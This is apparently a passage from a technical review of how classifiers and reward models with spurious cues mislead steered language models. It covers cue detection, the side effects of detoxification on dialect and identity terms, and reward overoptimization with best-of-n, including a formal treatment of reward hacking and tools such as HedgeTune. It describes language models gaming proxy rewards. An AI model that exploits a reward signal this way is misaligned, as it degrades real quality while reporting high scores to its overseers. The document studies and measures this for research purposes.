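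These figures probably overstate the reliance on overlap. When Joshi and colleagues took pairs with high overlap from MNLI, RoBERTa correctly classified 93.6% of those in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, and BERT 82.5%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passive sentences, so a classifier can fail on HANS because it processes their grammar poorly.

Some sentence structures are much harder for classifiers than others. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports results for HANS pairs in which the second sentence is a continuous part of the first, as in "The waiter beside the cook sang" and "The cook sang". Among pairs whose second sentence does not follow from the first, BERT classified only 1.4% correctly, and RoBERTa 30%. If a developer used such a classifier to keep summaries faithful to their source, steering would favor copied phrases even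 when copying them changes who did what.

### Length, formatting and flattery in reward models

A reward model compares whole responses, so their length, layout and tone can all become cues. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage one cue can do by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred responses in a training set and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair has the phrase, the odds are 16 to 1 (0.64 to 0.04) that it is the preferred one.

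In the test set, Yang and colleagues added the phrase to 30% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so it no longer indicated which response was better. The accuracy of a standard reward model fell to 59.2%, which is 11.4 points below that of the same model without the planted phrase. In 42% of the test pairs, only one response has the phrase. If the reward model had judged those pairs by the phrase alone and the rest as accurately as before, its accuracy would have been about 62%, so it seems to have judged those pairs almost entirely by the phrase. The starting model had also learned to write the phrase itself, which may have made the cue easier for the reward model to pick up. A version that Yang and colleagues designed to ignore such cues lost only 1.7 points. They use the phrase as a stand-in for flattery, although a fixed opening is a much simpler cue than agreement with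 a user's opinions.

Length can count for or against a response. Yang and colleagues compared their own reward model with others on maths solutions that the dataset had all marked as preferred, and the other models gave noticeably lower rewards to longer solutions. Ravuru and Srivastava searched for cues in RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected responses. In its "Focus" section, responses of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected, and those with more than three bullet points had 6.1 times the odds. In the section on factual accuracy, responses with section headers had 2.8 times the odds of being preferred. In the maths section, responses that opened with "let me help you solve this step by step" had 22.7 times the odds of being preferred. These are correlations in a benchmark, and Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test whether any reward model relies on them.

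Reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different language models when used for reinforcement learning. In Yang and colleagues' maths experiments, a standard reward model ranked 67.9% of pairs correctly and another design, InfoRM, ranked 66.1% correctly. After reinforcement learning, the language model trained with the standard one solved 67.8% of the problems, but the one trained with InfoRM solved 48.0%, down from 66.9% before training. Yang and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to length contributed, but they didn't isolate its effect.

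### The same fault in control codes

Systems without a guiding classifier can have this problem too. Some developers train a language model with control codes, which are labels such as "short" or "long" placed at the start of the input to let the user choose an attribute directly. In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues trained a headline generator this way. In their news data, a classifier given only the article predicted its headline's length label correctly 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always predicting "long". The headline generator had learned the same associations between articles and headline lengths. It produced the requested length 89.6% of the time when the request matched the length of the article's original headline, but only 64.1% when it didn't.

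Chai and colleagues retrained the system on articles paired with headlines of both lengths, which raised its success rate from 78.0% to 82.5% on a test set balanced in the same way. Adding GeDi-style guidance to the original system, with the article included in the scoring model's input, worked equally well, at 82.7%.

### How UNMASK looks for cues

Planting a cue shows that a classifier can learn it, but a developer usually needs to know which cues a classifier has already learned. UNMASK automates that search. Ravuru and Srivastava give OpenAI's GPT-4o batches of training examples without their labels and ask for surface patterns that recur in them. GPT-4o must write each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. One test checks whether the second sentence of a pair contains a negation such as "not" or "never". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the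 code matches the pattern's description, and GPT-4o repairs the code if it doesn't.

A program then runs every test on 5,000 examples. It keeps patterns that raise the odds of some label by a factor of at least 1.5, if the result is statistically significant and recurs on held-out examples. For MNLI, 172 distinct patterns remained from 625 proposals, and the program selected ten of them.

The steps so far only establish correlations in the data. UNMASK next checks whether the classifier predicts a pattern's usual label too often when the pattern is present but the true label is different. If so, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program reruns the test to confirm that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B relabels the rewritten examples without seeing the original labels. UNMASK counts the pattern as exploited if the classifier's probability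 for the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted rewrites kept the correct label.

The table gives five of the ten MNLI patterns.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average drop, BERT | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
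| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "There", "is" or similar in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | Neither |

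In all, BERT exploited nine patterns and RoBERTa six. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a classifier doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in principle, but the row is weak evidence for it, because the average drop on BERT was about as large as for negation and there were only 27 rewritten examples to test, so the lack of statistical significance may reflect the small sample.

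On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity labels, both classifiers relied on all ten patterns. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" lowered BERT's toxicity score by 67 points, and removing frequent uses of "you" lowered it by 40. The rewrites usually removed every pattern in a comment at once, so part of the 40-point drop may come from other words removed along with "you". Most of the other patterns were mentions of identity groups.

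Sentiment gave the opposite result. UNMASK found ten patterns in each of two sets of film reviews, mostly lists of words like "superb" and "stupid". Only 13 of the 20 patterns had enough examples to test, and BERT exploited none of those 13. The average change was under one point. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the label records. But the rewrites had to preserve the review's sentiment, so a glowing review that lost "superb" still contained other praise. The experiment doesn't show how much adding "superb" to a lukewarm review would raise the score, which is closer to what steering does.

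### What counts as spurious

UNMASK's formal definition of a spurious feature covers any pattern whose presence changes the probability of a label. Under this definition, the word "idiot" is a spurious feature of toxic comments, even though calling someone an idiot is a good example of toxicity. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) lists several competing definitions, and the choice of definition affects which cues a developer would try to remove.

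Gardner and colleagues take the broadest view, arguing that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" can appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They accept that the word is useful to a system that only has to sort film reviews, but they object that a system can use it without understanding how the review expresses an opinion.

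Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this treats very different words alike. On a site whose reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" are informative because they predict a positive label. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the label positive, so the label is invariant to that change, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. The correlation between "pizza" and positive labels is also much more likely to fail on new data, because it is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

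Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect the label without predicting it on its own. Suppose half of all positive reviews call the food "delicious" and half say it "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones call it "disappointing" and half say it "wasn't delicious". No single word predicts the label, yet adding or removing "wasn't" always reverses it. Real data almost never have this perfect balance, so nearly every word is at least slightly predictive. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task as well as statistics.

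Joshi and colleagues express the distinction as two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a text's label would change if the feature were replaced with something else that fits. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text without that label would produce it. "Spielberg" scores low on both for positive sentiment, so a classifier should ignore it. In the pair "The costs will grow" and "The costs will not grow", the word "not" is necessary for the contradiction, but adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence won't reliably create one, so a classifier has to use "not" together with the words around it. When Joshi and colleagues removed features of this kind from a model's internal representation, its performance dropped significantly.

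The two kinds of feature also call for different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests from sensitivity tests. An invariance test makes an irrelevant change, such as replacing "Spielberg", and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the prediction, such as removing "not".

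For steering, sufficiency matters more than necessity, because the language model raises its score by adding features. Gardner and colleagues' suspicion of "amazing" is therefore more relevant to steering than to sorting reviews. The word predicts approval because people tend to use it when they are pleased, but a steered model uses it because it raises the score. As a result, "an amazing wait for amazingly cold soup" can become more probable even though it expresses no approval. A sentiment classifier can ignore "pizza" without losing anything, but one that ignored "amazing" and every word like it could no longer recognise praise.

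## What happened when models were steered away from toxicity

The best-documented cases of a steered language model inheriting its classifier's errors involve toxicity. Two groups published experiments on this in 2021, when the faults of the common toxicity classifiers were already well known.

### Identity words and dialect

An early version of Perspective API rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Dixon and colleagues published this finding in 2018 as part of Jigsaw's own testing. Hartmann and colleagues call such openness rare among commercial providers. Online commenters often use words like "gay" in abuse, so these words were spuriously correlated with toxicity in the training data.

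Classifiers also give higher toxicity scores to text in African-American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the early evidence. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Davidson and colleagues (2019) found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

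The word "gay" can mislead a classifier even if every training label is correct, but with dialect, some of the labels are wrong. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became less likely to label it offensive. Errors learned from wrong labels are harder to detect, because a test set labelled the same way counts them as correct.

### Three ways to lower the score

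In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested the effects of using such classifiers to shape a language model. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried three methods of reducing its toxicity, separately and in combination.

The first method was to score every document in the training data, C4, with Perspective API, remove those above a threshold and train a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Only 0.6% of C4 scores 0.5 or more, so most of the documents the strictest filter removed were probably harmless by Perspective's own scores.

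The second method filtered the output. The program sampled up to four texts and returned the first one that a BERT classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity, or the lowest-scoring text if none passed. Welbl and colleagues used BERT to avoid using Perspective both to select the texts and to score them. But the BERT classifier was trained on Jigsaw's CivilComments dataset, so the two classifiers probably share some errors. The third method was PPLM, which shifts the language model's stored states along a classifier's gradient.

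Researchers measured the results with RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that Gehman and colleagues introduced in 2020. It has 100,000 openings taken from English web text, some toxic and some not. The language model writes 25 continuations of each opening, each 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them for toxicity. The benchmark's "probability of toxicity" is the share of openings with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5. Researchers can also run the test without any opening.

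| Method | No opening | Non-toxic opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The rates look high because they measure the chance that at least one of 25 texts scores above 0.5. When the model is given no opening text, a probability of 0.16 means that about 0.7% of individual texts score above 0.5, and 0.01 means about 0.04%. The output filter did better than PPLM in every column, although it samples at most four texts.

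Part of the measured toxicity came from the benchmark itself. It stops generation after exactly 20 tokens, which can cut a word like "assembly" to "ass", and the classifier then rates the text as toxic. Welbl and colleagues repeated the test with up to 100 tokens and removed unfinished sentences. With non-toxic openings, the standard model's result fell from 0.44 to 0.37, and the result for the model trained with the strictest filter fell from 0.17 to 0.04, even though longer texts leave more room for something toxic. The extra context probably helped the classifier too, so cut-off words may not explain the whole drop.

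### What people thought of the remaining high scores

Welbl and colleagues then asked 49 annotators to rate 300 continuations for each method, with at least three ratings per text. They deliberately oversampled high-scoring texts and corrected for this in the averages. The methods did reduce toxicity, since people also found the detoxified models' texts less toxic on average. Methods with lower Perspective scores generally had lower toxicity ratings from people.

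However, annotators considered most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 after strong detoxification to be harmless. For the model with the strictest training filter plus the output filter, Perspective gave 0.90 to a description of a beer with a hint of fennel pollen and 0.95 to an advertisement for double-bass lessons. Welbl and colleagues point out that Perspective was trained on forum comments, so a language model's output is outside its training domain.

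The remaining alarms can be mostly false if detoxification removes a larger share of the toxic texts than of the harmless ones. Suppose a model writes 80 toxic and 20 harmless texts that score above 0.75. If detoxification removes 90% of the toxic texts but only half of the harmless ones, 8 toxic and 10 harmless texts remain. The share of false alarms rises from 20% to 56%, even though their number falls from 20 to 10.

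Perspective's scores also became less useful for ranking texts. Among high-scoring continuations of toxic openings, the correlation between the scores and human ratings was 0.65 for the standard model and 0.13 for the model trained with the strictest filter. But with PPLM, the overall correlation was higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.49 without any detoxification. Only three texts from all three methods combined scored above 0.75, too few to judge how reliable such scores were.

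Many of the flagged texts (those scoring above 0.5) contained identity words. In the standard model's output, 4.1% of flagged texts mentioned the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all texts. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of flagged texts did. The filtered model may not have used the word more often, because it produced far fewer flagged texts overall. One of the researchers read 50 such texts and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

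Dialect had a similar effect on the scores. When the openings were tweets, the standard model's probability of toxicity was 0.72 for African-American English and 0.59 for mainstream American English. The strictest training filter reduced these to 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters saw no clear difference between the dialects. Their average ratings were 0.11 and 0.10 for the standard model's continuations and 0.02 and 0.04 for the filtered model's, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04. However, nobody had told the raters that African Americans sometimes use reclaimed slurs harmlessly, and each average comes from only 100 texts.

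### What the filtered models could no longer predict

The annotators noticed little change in writing quality. The shares of texts they found grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the opening stayed within 4 percentage points of the standard model's. But the researchers had removed very repetitive PPLM texts before the annotators saw them, so the comparison leaves out some of PPLM's worst output.

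The differences were much larger when the models had to predict existing text. This is usually measured by the loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. With the strictest training filter, loss rose by 0.17 on the documents that Perspective rated least toxic (a 19% increase in perplexity) and by 0.90 on those it rated most toxic (about 2.5 times the perplexity). On a test of using information from much earlier in a text, the model's accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the 41.9% of an unfiltered model less than a third its size.

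Besides raising the loss on insults, which a developer may want, filtering raised the loss on ordinary text about some groups more than others. Welbl and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia sentences. The standard model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but after filtering, the loss was higher for actresses. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering, and their loss rose the most. Filtering also raised the loss more on tweets in African-American English than on mainstream tweets, and their loss was already higher (5.53 against 4.77). Only 0.07% of C4 documents are in this dialect.

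Loss can also miss severe bias, as Welbl and colleagues prove for output filters. Let p(x) be the language model's probability for a text x, and let the filter accept x with probability c(x), which is never below some small number ε. The filtered model's probability is

p′(x) = p(x) · c(x) / Z ≥ ε · p(x)

where Z is the average acceptance rate and can't exceed 1. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most −(log ε) / n. Suppose a filter rejects texts about actresses except once in 100 million times. The system would practically never write about an actress, but the loss on a 100-token text about one would rise by at most 0.18. A large gap in loss between groups is thus good evidence of bias, but a small gap isn't good evidence of fairness.

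### The same pattern in GPT-2

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four methods to a medium-sized GPT-2: fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and choosing the least toxic of ten texts. All four depended on labels from CivilComments.

Their comparison controlled for content better because it paired tweets in African-American English with mainstream English versions of the same tweets. They also collected tweets that mention minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim", and used Perspective to remove toxic ones. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the non-toxic mainstream tweets and by 4.3 on the identity tweets. These figures may understate the problem, since the filter also removed any harmless tweets that Perspective had wrongly flagged.

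GeDi produced the largest gap between dialects. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on mainstream English, and with strong steering the ratio approached 400. Perplexity becomes enormous when a model gives a few words almost no probability, and GeDi can do this to any word its classifier associates with toxicity, so the ratio doesn't mean that the model wrote 400 times worse.

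Xu and colleagues therefore also tested the text that the models wrote. They gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and crowdworkers compared the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods made the text less toxic but worse by most measures of quality, and quality fell more when the tweet was in African-American English. When judging which text kept to the topic better, crowdworkers preferred GeDi's to GPT-2's only half as often in that dialect as in mainstream English. One of GeDi's continuations read "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u", so avoiding a dialect can also produce unreadable text.

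Both groups found that detoxification did the most damage to language by and about minorities, although they used different models and mostly different methods. Their findings on writing quality differ, probably because they tested it differently. Welbl and colleagues asked whether each text was acceptable, mostly with openings from web pages, while Xu and colleagues asked which of two texts was better and analysed the dialects separately. A preference for GPT-2's continuation doesn't show how bad the other one was, and Welbl and colleagues object that comparing pairs can exaggerate small changes in text that was never toxic.

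Xu and colleagues blame the biased labels, because four quite different methods that relied on them produced the same pattern. This is plausible, but they didn't repeat the experiment with corrected labels. Some of the general rise in perplexity came from the difference between the training comments and the test tweets. That difference can't easily explain the gap between two versions of the same tweet, unless the mainstream English version is closer to the comments.

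### Newer classifiers and reward models

More recent studies have tested classifiers and reward models for these biases directly, without using them to steer a language model. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African-American English as for standard English. Differences in what the texts discuss could also affect this ratio, so it isn't a pure measure of dialect bias.

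Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. They conclude that the services often treat identity terms such as "black" as signs of hate speech. In the worst case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 of the 400 were hateful. On the same collection, ToxiGen, where most of the hate speech contains no slurs, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. A language model steered by a score like Perspective's could learn to avoid rude words and still express contempt for a group.

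Many developers now use guardrails, which are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrails and some older filters on sentences from the web. One of the older filters flags any sentence that contains a word from a list of sexual words. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mention different groups.

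| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |

The rates are high because every sentence in this sample had already been flagged by at least one older filter. As the last row shows, sentences about women and transgender people contained words on the list more often, so the gaps may be due to sexual content rather than identity. This may also explain why Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, since the word list flagged 99.3% of them.

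Even so, the guardrails often flagged text that people would keep. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those a guardrail had flagged. But Stranisci and colleagues oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure doesn't apply to flagged text in general.

Reward models show a dialect bias too. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used a program to translate 1,843 prompts and their responses into African-American English and tested 17 reward models. The models' accuracy at picking the better response fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model preferred a refusal, but after translation it preferred the response that gave out a PIN.

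All 17 reward models also gave higher rewards to responses in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African-American English. A language model trained or steered with these rewards would tend to avoid the dialect. Speakers of the dialect may not always mind this, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English. On tweets and other texts that people wrote themselves, nine of the reward models preferred African-American English and six preferred mainstream English. Those texts had no prompts, which reward models normally need, so neither test shows how strong the bias is in ordinary use.

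Filtering training data, the first method Welbl and colleagues tried, remains common. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found in *What Are They Filtering Out?* that filters which remove harmful text also leave vulnerable groups less represented in the data. Toxicity filters may not always be responsible, though. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, includes a test of how well a billion-parameter language model predicts each term. The results were related to a text-quality filter's scores, but not significantly to a toxicity filter's scores.

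### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API stopped taking new usage requests after February 2026 and will close at the end of the year. Jigsaw won't help users move to another service. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat the 2021 measurements with the original tool.

Toxicity scores from Perspective were hard to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained it without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a later rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts in which about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although the texts were the same. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. A new detoxification method could therefore seem better than an old one only because its developers ran the test later.

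The review also describes how researchers often used Perspective to evaluate systems that had learned from its scores. DExperts, for example, used training data that Perspective had labelled, and Perspective was then used to measure how toxic its output was. If Perspective wrongly associates a dialect with toxicity, a model that avoids the dialect gets a lower toxicity score.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study them. Perspective's replacements may have similar faults. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. According to its documentation, it rates swearing as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

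## How the failure grows with steering strength, and where to stop

Most of the detoxification experiments tested each method at only one or a few strengths. Typically, when the strength is raised gradually, the classifier's score keeps rising, but the real quality of the text rises only at first and then falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to systematically measure this curve, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the results.

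Quality rose and fell both with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-n: gain in quality = d · (A − B · d)

reinforcement learning: gain in quality = d · (A − B · log d)

A reflects how fast quality rises at first, and B reflects how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller B, so quality peaked later and higher. The language model's size mattered much less. Quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

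According to the best-of-n formula, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. If quality peaked at n = 32, for example, losing the entire gain would take about 60,000 draws. Best-of-n users therefore have a lot of room for error.

The curve also appears when true quality is measured by something other than another reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, the share of school maths problems that best-of-n solved rose and then fell as n grew. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports something similar for ARGS, which steers word by word. With stronger steering, the average reward rose, but ARGS won or tied less than 40% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, down from a higher share with weaker steering.

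### The winner's curse

A text can get a high score because it is good or because the classifier overrates it. Choosing the highest-scoring of many texts favours both quality and overrating, so the winner's score is usually too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

Suppose the classifier's score is the sum of quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The sample chosen by best-of-16 then has an average score of 2.5 and an average quality of 1.25. With best-of-1,024, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between score and quality grows, but quality still rises. Gao and colleagues prove that it always does with this kind of random error, so this simple form of the winner's curse explains why quality rises less than the score, but not why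 it would fall.

Quality declines only if the texts with the very highest scores are worse than those just below them. *Whether or Where?* (2026) states that best-of-n will eventually get worse as n increases if average true quality falls at the top of the classifier's ranking.

The complaints about cold soup on an anniversary show how this can happen. Suppose, as before, that they make up 1% of a model's reviews and score higher than all the others, and that the classifier ranks the other 99% perfectly. Let each ordinary review's quality equal its rank, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let each complaint's quality be 0.

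| Draws (n) | Average rank of the winner | Average quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 3.62 |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | about 0 | 5.93 |

This classifier would put 98% of random pairs of reviews in the right order, so it would score very well on an ordinary accuracy test. *Whether or Where?* criticises the usual tests of reward models for relying on this kind of accuracy, because best-of-n depends on the tiny fraction of texts with the highest scores.

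### What the KL divergence leaves out

The last column of the table is in nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. It follows from the ranks alone. The chance that all n drafts rank below u is uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, while a single random draft has density 1 at every rank. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between these densities:

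KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u) = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is the upper limit of Beirami and colleagues, and it is exact only if no two drafts can tie.

The formula doesn't depend on the classifier. If a program ranked texts by an arbitrary code computed from their letters, the formula would still give 1.84 nats for best-of-16, but quality wouldn't change.

KL divergence also doesn't show which texts became more likely. For example, the gibberish about soup had a probability of one in a million. Best-of-400 has a KL divergence of about 5 nats, and it returns the gibberish at most 0.04% of the time because it can make any text at most 400 times as likely. Another method with the same divergence could write the gibberish 41% of the time.

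Gao and colleagues found that quality rose and then fell over a much larger range of KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. When they plotted quality against the small reward model's score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### The hacking threshold

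*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the stopping point. Let θ be a setting that, when increased, raises both the average score and the KL divergence, such as n in best-of-n. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some value of θ, average true quality is always lower than at that value, although the score keeps rising. The hacking threshold is the value at which this decline begins. In the anniversary example, the threshold is 9 or 10 draws, which give exactly the same quality.

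Their main theorem says that as θ grows, average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. It makes three main assumptions:

- True quality has an upper and a lower limit.
- The scores are ranks, spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- Raising θ always shifts probability from lower ranks towards higher ones. (The technical name is a monotone likelihood ratio.)

Best-of-n satisfies the last condition, but the theorem is still too strong as stated. Suppose that texts are good (quality 1) if they rank between 0.5 and 0.9 or between 0.99 and 0.999, and bad (quality 0) otherwise. The average quality of best-of-n is then

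0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ

This peaks at 0.63 when n = 3, falls to 0.27 around n = 26, and rises again to 0.70 around n = 250 before its final decline. The proof mistakenly applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with θ.

For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if quality plotted against rank has a single hump. The anniversary example has this shape, because quality rises steadily until the complaints and then drops. The curve might not have this shape if the classifier has several different faults.

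Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible courses:

- **Monotonic improvement:** quality rises throughout, because the highest-scoring texts really are the best.
- **Reward hacking:** quality rises and then falls, as in the anniversary example.
- **Reward grokking:** quality falls and then rises. This could happen if empty slogans score well but detailed praise scores even better.
- **Immediate decline:** any steering makes the text worse, for example because someone swapped the classifier's labels.

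They predict how quality will change as steering gets stronger by checking whether it rises or falls with rank at the very bottom and the very top of the ranking. The trend at the top does determine what happens at large n, but the trend at the bottom is a poor guide for best-of-n, because even a single draw can come from anywhere in the ranking. If quality rises only over the lowest few ranks and falls over all the others, best-of-n makes the text worse from the second draw on.

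### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Hedging means relying less on the single highest score. Soft best-of-n draws n texts and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 every text is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The user has to set both n and λ.

Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce, has only one setting, μ. The program draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many texts and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner's rank u then has the density

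(μu + 1) · exp( μ(u − 1) )

The best possible distribution for a given KL divergence has a density proportional to exp(λu), which is nearly the same shape as Best-of-Poisson's. When both have the same average rank, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats. Best-of-Poisson therefore samples almost exactly from the steering target with little compute, provided the target uses ranks instead of raw scores. But it doesn't make a bad classifier safer, because quality still peaks and then falls as μ grows.

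HedgeTune is an algorithm for finding the peak. It takes a sample of texts with both a classifier score and a true-quality score, converts the classifier scores to ranks, and finds the setting at which quality stops rising. For best-of-n, it solves

∫ q(u) · (1 + n · log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where q(u) is the true quality of texts at rank u. The middle factor is negative at low ranks and positive at high ones, so the equation balances what a slightly larger n would lose at low ranks against what it would gain at high ones. In the anniversary example the solution is n = 9.5. If quality turns more than once, HedgeTune may return a low point, such as n = 26 in the example with two peaks. Plotting the whole curve would avoid this and needs no extra data.

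#### The experiments

Khalaf and colleagues first tested hedging with an error they created. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, treated a reward model's scores as the true quality, and made a faulty copy of the scores that reversed the order of the best summaries. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the ideal λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached roughly 50.

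A more realistic test used small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one, AlpacaRM, which also supplied the true-quality scores. In some runs, noise was added to 25% of the labels. The test covered 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Where quality peaked and then fell, tuning n, μ or λ kept it at the peak. If a reward model's scores conflicted with AlpacaRM's from the start, the best choice was not to steer.

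Hedging seems to help less with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-n with 75 candidate actions per choice. It reports a modest improvement, and no single steering strength was best on both of its measures for every type of error.

Choosing n well may matter more than replacing best-of-n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons its responses win. The paper also proposes a version whose performance doesn't fall as n grows.

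#### What the true-quality scores cost

HedgeTune needs true-quality scores as well as the classifier's scores. In the experiment with AlpacaRM, Khalaf and colleagues had a true-quality score for each of about 10 million responses. A developer who steers a language model towards positive reviews has none and would have to pay people to rate the text.

A small random sample can miss the problem. If 1% of reviews are anniversary complaints, there is a 37% chance that 100 rated reviews include none of them. Quality would then seem to rise up to the top of the ranking, and HedgeTune would find no stopping point. A sample of 1,000 reviews would contain about ten such complaints, but with three ratings per review and a minute per rating, it would take 50 hours to rate.

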